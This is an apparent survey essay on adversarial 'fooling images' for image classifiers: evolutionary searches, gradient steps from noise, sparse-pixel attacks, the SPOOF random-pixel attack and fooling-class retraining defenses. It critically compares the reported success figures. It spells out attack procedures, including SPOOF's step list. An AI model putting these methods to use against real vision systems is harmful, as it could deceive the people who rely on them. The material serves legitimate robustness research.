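The evolutionary search of Nguyen and colleagues uses no gradients and keeps one champion image for each class. At every step, the program copies a random champion, alters the copy at random and reads the network's score for each class. The copy replaces the champion of every class in which it scores higher, so a single query can improve the champion of any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

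The search used two ways of encoding an image. In the direct encoding, each pixel value is a separate number that starts as uniform noise and mutates independently. In the other, a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) computes each pixel's color from its coordinates. Its units apply functions such as sines and bell curves, which produce stripes and symmetry, so one mutation can change a pattern across the whole picture. Like the fooling generator, a CPPN is a small network that outputs an image, but evolution randomly changes its wiring as well as its weights.

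On MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the CPPN version reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, while the direct version reached only 21.59% after 20,000 and passed 99% for just 45 classes. Nguyen and colleagues also tried a third method, starting from the average ImageNet photograph plus faint noise and following the gradient of the target class's softmax output until it reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable, suggesting that noise-like fooling images are less rare on ImageNet than the direct version's results had implied.

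Gupta and colleagues later showed that the direct version had mainly needed a longer search. Their rerun on AlexNet reached 25.89% with the original settings, which amount to 8,000 queries per class, and 99.91% with 50,000 queries per class and a larger population.

The bred images are partly specific to the network they were bred to fool. Nguyen and colleagues showed CPPN images to a second AlexNet trained from different random weights. The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6.1%. Averaging the scores of three different networks didn't prevent fooling. A search against the average still found images that scored above 90% for 231 classes.

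### Gradient steps from noise

An appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* suggests that evolution is more work than the problem requires, except perhaps on ImageNet. The attacker draws a noise image $x$ from a normal distribution and takes one step toward the target class $i$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \nabla_x\, p(y = i \mid x).$$

If the step fails, the attacker draws new noise and tries again. On a CIFAR-10 network, one step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks and 24.7% for airplanes, the hardest class. Even for airplanes, an attacker would need only about four draws on average. (The figures 75.3 and 24.7 add up to exactly 100. That may be a coincidence, but one of them could also be a slip for the other's complement.)

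Success in this test means a confidence of at least 50%, far below the thresholds used by Spigler and by Kardan and Stanley. The appendix also gives no limits on pixel values. In a related MNIST test, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of its values fall outside the range from 0 to 1. An MNIST network gave some class more than 50% confidence on 98.35% of these noise images without any gradient step. The large input values may partly explain this result, since ReLU-like networks tend to become more confident as inputs grow in magnitude.

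The class a network assigns to plain noise is weak evidence of which classes are easy to reach. The CIFAR-10 network never labeled noise "truck", yet one step toward "truck" always worked. The class assigned to noise most often also varies between networks. The MNIST network in the appendix never labeled noise "8" with more than 50% confidence, while Kardan and Stanley's ordinary network labeled most of its noise "8".

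Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, started from noise, took 100 small steps, and clipped the images to the valid range. The networks they tested included public MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone adversarial training. The search reached 100% confidence for all ten classes on each of these adversarially trained networks, although a few of the MNIST images faintly resembled the target digit. Training against small changes to real images had not stopped the networks from responding confidently to images far from real ones.

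Small networks with a strong penalty on their weights did better. One trained on MNIST gave 35% to 52% confidence to the examples shown in the paper, which looked like digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 with both the penalty and adversarial training gave 29% to 54%, but it classified only 56% of real test images correctly. The paper doesn't report how many real images would pass a confidence threshold, so the low scores may partly reflect a classifier that rarely gives high confidence to any image.

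Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, again used a single step but counted a success whenever the network ranked the target class first, however low its confidence. For one small CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was close to its peak when the step changed each value by 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. With a 50% confidence threshold, the rate at that step size would have been 0%. Fifty smaller steps from grey noise gave the same network confidences of 41% to 81%, so the 0% reflects the limits of the one-step search more than the network's resistance to fooling.

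### A few pixels on a blank image

Bred images often keep traces of the target class, such as red stitching for "baseball". Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, tested whether a network would respond to images without such traces. Their sparse fooling images have a single background color and at most $k$ altered pixels.

They prove when such images exist for a linear classifier with two classes. Let $\delta_d$ be the difference between the two classes' weights for pixel $d$. On a black background, only the altered pixels contribute to the logit gap, and the attacker's best choice is to turn the $k$ pixels with the largest positive $\delta_d$ white. With pixels between 0 and 1 and no bias terms, a confidence of $M$ is possible exactly when

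$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \;\le\; \sum_{d\,\in\,\text{top } k} \delta_d .$$

For 99% confidence, the left side is 4.6, so five white pixels would need an average weight difference of 0.92. If every useful pixel had a weight difference of 0.05, the attacker would need 92 of them. Sparse fooling therefore needs a few pixels with strong effects, whereas an attack on the whole image can add up many weak effects.

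Kumano and colleagues used differential evolution to find the pixels for real networks. The search keeps 500 candidate lists of pixel positions and colors. It makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third, and keeps the new one if the target's confidence rises. On CIFAR-10, the search ran for 3,000 rounds, or about 1.5 million queries per image.

Against VGG16, altering five pixels of a black image gave an average confidence of 99% for all ten classes. On a blue image, the search never raised the confidence for cars above 0%, even with 125 altered pixels. ResNet50 labeled a plain green image "plane" with 99% confidence, with no pixels altered.

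The search clearly caused some of the failures. With a green background and "bird" as the target, VGG16's average confidence fell from 74% to 31% when the limit rose from five altered pixels to 25. Raising the limit can't lower the best possible score, because the attacker can leave the extra pixels unchanged. Kumano and colleagues also used gradients to match the second-to-last layer's response to a real photograph, much like the hidden-layer attack described by Tramèr and colleagues. This method did find blue images for cars, though with more altered pixels.

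On ImageNet, almost all the five-pixel images failed to fool ResNet50, with 250,000 queries each. A search of up to 30 million queries found a grey image with ten altered pixels that the network labeled "centipede" with 91% confidence. Gupta and colleagues overlook this image when they write that the method produced no fooling images on ImageNet. They cite the journal version, *Sparse fooling images* (2023), rather than the preprint, which reports the image.

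### SPOOF

The attack that Gupta and colleagues introduced in December 2025, SPOOF, is simpler than any of the evolutionary searches:

1. Start with a black image of 224 by 224 pixels.
2. Pick a random pixel and one of its three color channels.
3. Set that value to a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the change if the target class's confidence rises, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat until the search has used 50,000 queries.

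The program works on 1,000 images in parallel, one for each class. Each image has 150,528 color values, and 50,000 random picks cover only about 28% of them.

Gupta and colleagues attacked AlexNet, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches). They also reran both evolutionary attacks. The last column gives the share of classes they count as fooled.

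| Classifier | Search | Queries per class | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Classes fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Direct evolution | 8,000 | 25.89% | 37.83% | 65.40% |
| AlexNet | Direct evolution | 50,000 | 99.91% | 93.76% | 99.14% |
| AlexNet | CPPN evolution | 50,000 | 99.15% | 91.43% | 98.72% |
| AlexNet | SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% |
| ResNet-50 | Direct evolution | 8,000 | 28.67% | 35.02% | 81.34% |
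| ResNet-50 | Direct evolution | 50,000 | 79.51% | 71.52% | 96.44% |
| ResNet-50 | CPPN evolution | 50,000 | 81.82% | 72.77% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-50 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct evolution | 8,000 | 95.08% | 93.49% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | Direct evolution | 50,000 | 99.49% | 99.13% | 100% |
| ViT-B/16 | CPPN evolution | 50,000 | 92.41% | 87.23% | 99.68% |
| ViT-B/16 | SPOOF | 50,000 | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% |

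SPOOF changed a median of 2.35% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.25% for ResNet-50 and 3.62% for ViT-B/16, while the evolutionary attacks changed every pixel. SPOOF was also faster, taking 0.20 hours on AlexNet, compared with 1.92 for direct evolution and 73.80 for CPPN evolution with the same number of queries.

On AlexNet, though, both evolutionary attacks did better than SPOOF by every measure in the table, with the same number of queries. SPOOF's clearest advantage in confidence was on ResNet-50.

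SPOOF kept at most about 5,500 changes. If each color value had a fixed effect on the target's score, about half of the values SPOOF tried would have helped, and it would have kept more than 20,000. The effect of a pixel must therefore depend heavily on the rest of the image. Adding up small independent slopes explains fairly well why fooling inputs exist, but it predicts the results of this search badly.

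ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool under both SPOOF and direct evolution. SPOOF raised its median confidence to 95% after only 13,700 queries. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state of the art, but its design dates from 2020. The three networks probably also differ in how they were trained, so the results don't show that the transformer architecture itself makes a network more vulnerable.

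SPOOF also depended on the starting image. It worked best from black, somewhat more slowly from white, and worst from random noise. The fooling generator starts from grey noise, but it may not have the same difficulty because it follows gradients.

Gupta and colleagues describe the attacks of Nguyen and colleagues as the only earlier ones at ImageNet scale, but there is at least one other case. Katanyukul and Nakjai (2021), in *Recognition Awareness*, made 15,000 fooling images for AlexNet by altering random noise, with a confidence threshold of 90% and every pixel between 0 and 255. They used the images to test a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, not to measure how easily AlexNet is fooled.

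### Retraining with a "fooling" class

An obvious defense is to collect fooling images, add them to the training data as an extra class and retrain the network. On MNIST, Nguyen and colleagues did this 14 times in a row. Each time, an evolutionary search produced new fooling images, with median confidences between 72.5% and 99.97%.

The defense looked much better on ImageNet. Training a new AlexNet with 9,000 CPPN images in a 1,001st class for fooling images cut the median confidence reached by CPPN evolution from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN pictures, which people had bred on a website, into the fooling class. It had apparently learned to detect the style of CPPN images, which is easy to distinguish from photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether the new network would resist noise or sparse images.

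Kumano and colleagues found a similar limit on CIFAR-10. They retrained a VGG16 network four times on sparse images with black backgrounds. The final network recognized every held-out image of this kind, and new searches on black backgrounds succeeded 19% of the time, down from 99% before retraining. The rate still varied by class, and was 75% for cars and 0% for frogs. On white backgrounds, which were not in the retraining images, the search succeeded 99% of the time.

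Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each classifier, using 10,000 fooling images. The table shows median confidence before and after.

| Classifier | CPPN evolution, 2,000 queries | Direct evolution, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries before and 150,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% → 83.97% | 99.91% → 99.72% | 96.85% → 97.24% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 98.02% → 99.72% |
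| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% → 75.42% | 99.49% → 99.95% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

After retraining, SPOOF still fooled all three networks, but it had three times as many queries as before. Its higher scores therefore don't mean that retraining was useless, and Gupta and colleagues say retraining delayed the attack. Retraining protected ResNet-50 well against direct evolution, which had the same budget as before.

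Retraining only the last layer may have greatly affected the result. With the earlier layers frozen, the network can only add one more boundary through features it already computes. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a whole AlexNet on a similar number of CPPN images, the same attack's effect fell by 76 percentage points, compared with seven here. Gupta and colleagues didn't test SPOOF against a fully retrained network, so the claim that a fooling class doesn't stop it applies only to last-layer retraining.

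### The searches side by side

"Scores" in the second column means that the attacker needs only the classifier's softmax outputs.

| Search | Access | What changes | What keeps values in range | Start | Budget | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, Kardan and Stanley | Gradients | Weights of one layer | Sigmoid | Grey noise | 10,000 updates per trial | Share of trials above 99% |
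| Direct evolution, Nguyen and colleagues | Scores | Every pixel value | Integers from 0 to 255 | Uniform noise | 8,000 queries per ImageNet class | Median confidence |
| CPPN evolution, Nguyen and colleagues | Scores | Weights and wiring of a CPPN | CPPN outputs color values | CPPN without hidden units | 2,000 queries per ImageNet class | Median confidence |
| Gradient ascent, Nguyen and colleagues | Gradients | Every pixel value | Not stated | Average photograph with faint noise | Until 99.99% | Confidence reached |
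| One step, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* | Gradients | Every pixel value | Not stated | Normal noise | One step per draw | Share of steps reaching 50% |
| Repeated steps, Galloway and colleagues | Gradients | Every pixel value | Clipping | Faint noise | 100 steps | Confidence reached |
| Differential evolution, Kumano and colleagues | Scores | Place and color of a few pixels | Clipping | One flat color | 1.5 million queries per CIFAR-10 image | Average confidence |
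| SPOOF, Gupta and colleagues | Scores | One color value at a time | Random draws from 0 to 1 | Black image | 50,000 queries per class | Median confidence, share of classes fooled |

The budget column can't be used to rank the methods directly by efficiency, because it counts updates for the generator and queries for SPOOF. One generator update uses the slopes for all the pixels at once, while one SPOOF query tests a single change to a single value.

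### Why the success figures don't compare

A fooling rate is the share of trials that pass a confidence threshold, while a median is the confidence that at least half of the classes reach. Suppose an attack reaches 89% confidence for every class of one network. The median is 89%, but the fooling rate at a 90% threshold is zero. If the attack reaches 99.9% for 51% of another network's classes and 0% for the rest, the median is 99.9% and the fooling rate at the same threshold is 51%.

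SPOOF's results on AlexNet resemble the second case, with a median score of 96.85% and a mean of 75.42%. If both figures summarize the same 1,000 class scores, the better half averages between 96.85% and 100%, so the worse half averages only 51% to 54%. By the same calculation, the worse half averages 59% to 61% on ResNet-50 and about 99% on ViT-B/16. The medians for AlexNet and ResNet-50 therefore don't reflect the many classes for which SPOOF fooled the network poorly or not at all.

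The "classes fooled" column can't replace a fooling rate, because Gupta and colleagues state no confidence threshold for it. The threshold can't be high, since direct evolution with 8,000 queries counted as fooling 81.34% of ResNet-50's classes even though half of them had a confidence of 28.67% or less. A class probably counts as fooled whenever it is the top prediction, which can require very little confidence when there are 1,000 classes.

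The medians and means limit what the fooling rates could be at the usual thresholds. For example, at most 84% of AlexNet's classes could have passed 90%, because otherwise the mean would have been above 75.42%.

| Classifier | Classes fooled by SPOOF, as reported | Possible share above 90% | Possible share above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.12% | 50% to 84% | At most 50% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.04% | 50% to 88% | At most 50% |
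| ViT-B/16 | 100% | At least 94% | At least 50% |

SPOOF fooled AlexNet and ResNet-50 on at most half of the classes by Kardan and Stanley's 99% standard. Even with the same standard, this share differs from their fooling rate, which counts repeated trials for each class.

The same confidence threshold also means different things for different classifiers. Spigler's ordinary MNIST network classified 99.23% of real digits correctly with more than 90% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that AlexNet classified 57.4% of real photographs correctly, and that its median confidence on those photographs was 86.7%. Fewer than half of its correct answers can therefore have had more than 90% confidence, which amounts to less than 29% of all the photographs. A fooling image that AlexNet classifies with 99% confidence scores higher than most of the photographs it classifies correctly.

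In an extreme case, Kumano and colleagues attacked a capsule network, a design that tracks how the parts of an object fit together. The network's average confidence on real digits was only 20%, so the fact that its confidence on sparse MNIST images never passed 21% is weak evidence that it resists fooling.

### What carries over from MNIST to ImageNet

Score-based searches find fooling inputs for both kinds of classifier. SPOOF also worked on LeNet, a small MNIST network, where it reached 99.68% confidence by changing about 165 pixels, or 21% of the image. That is fewer pixels than it usually needed on ImageNet, but a much larger share of the image.

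Having 1,000 classes is less of an obstacle to fooling a classifier than it may seem. If all classes start tied, an attacker reaches 99% confidence by raising the target's logit 6.8 above the others when there are ten classes, and 11.5 when there are 1,000. Meanwhile, the number of values the attacker can change grows from 784 to 150,528.

Similar classes are a greater obstacle. Dogs and cats were among the hardest targets in both Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN search and Kumano and colleagues' sparse search. ImageNet has many separate classes for dog breeds, and a change that raises the logit for "golden retriever" tends to raise the logits for other breeds too. If even one other breed's logit stays within 1 of the target's, the target's confidence can't exceed 73%. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the network overfits dogs and cats less because it has seen so many of them. MNIST has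 no similar group of near-duplicate classes, so fooling rates on MNIST don't measure this difficulty.

The generator doesn't scale up unchanged. A single layer with 150,528 inputs and outputs would have 22.7 billion weights, or about 91 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, before counting Adam's running averages. An attacker could use a shorter random input, or drop the layer and optimize the 150,528 pre-activations directly. If the layer kept its full size, the published learning rate would be too high, because with plain gradient descent the much longer random input would raise the effective rate on the pre-activations from 0.0026 to about 0.5.

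None of the attacks compared above uses Kardan and Stanley's generator against an ImageNet classifier. The closest is Despraz and colleagues' untrained convolutional generator, which mostly produced recognizable pictures. The targets also don't include a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the generator or such a model would fare, though other researchers may have run either test. A vision-language model has no fixed list of classes, so testing one would need its own measure of success, such as how often it names an object when the question allows the answer "nothing recognizable".
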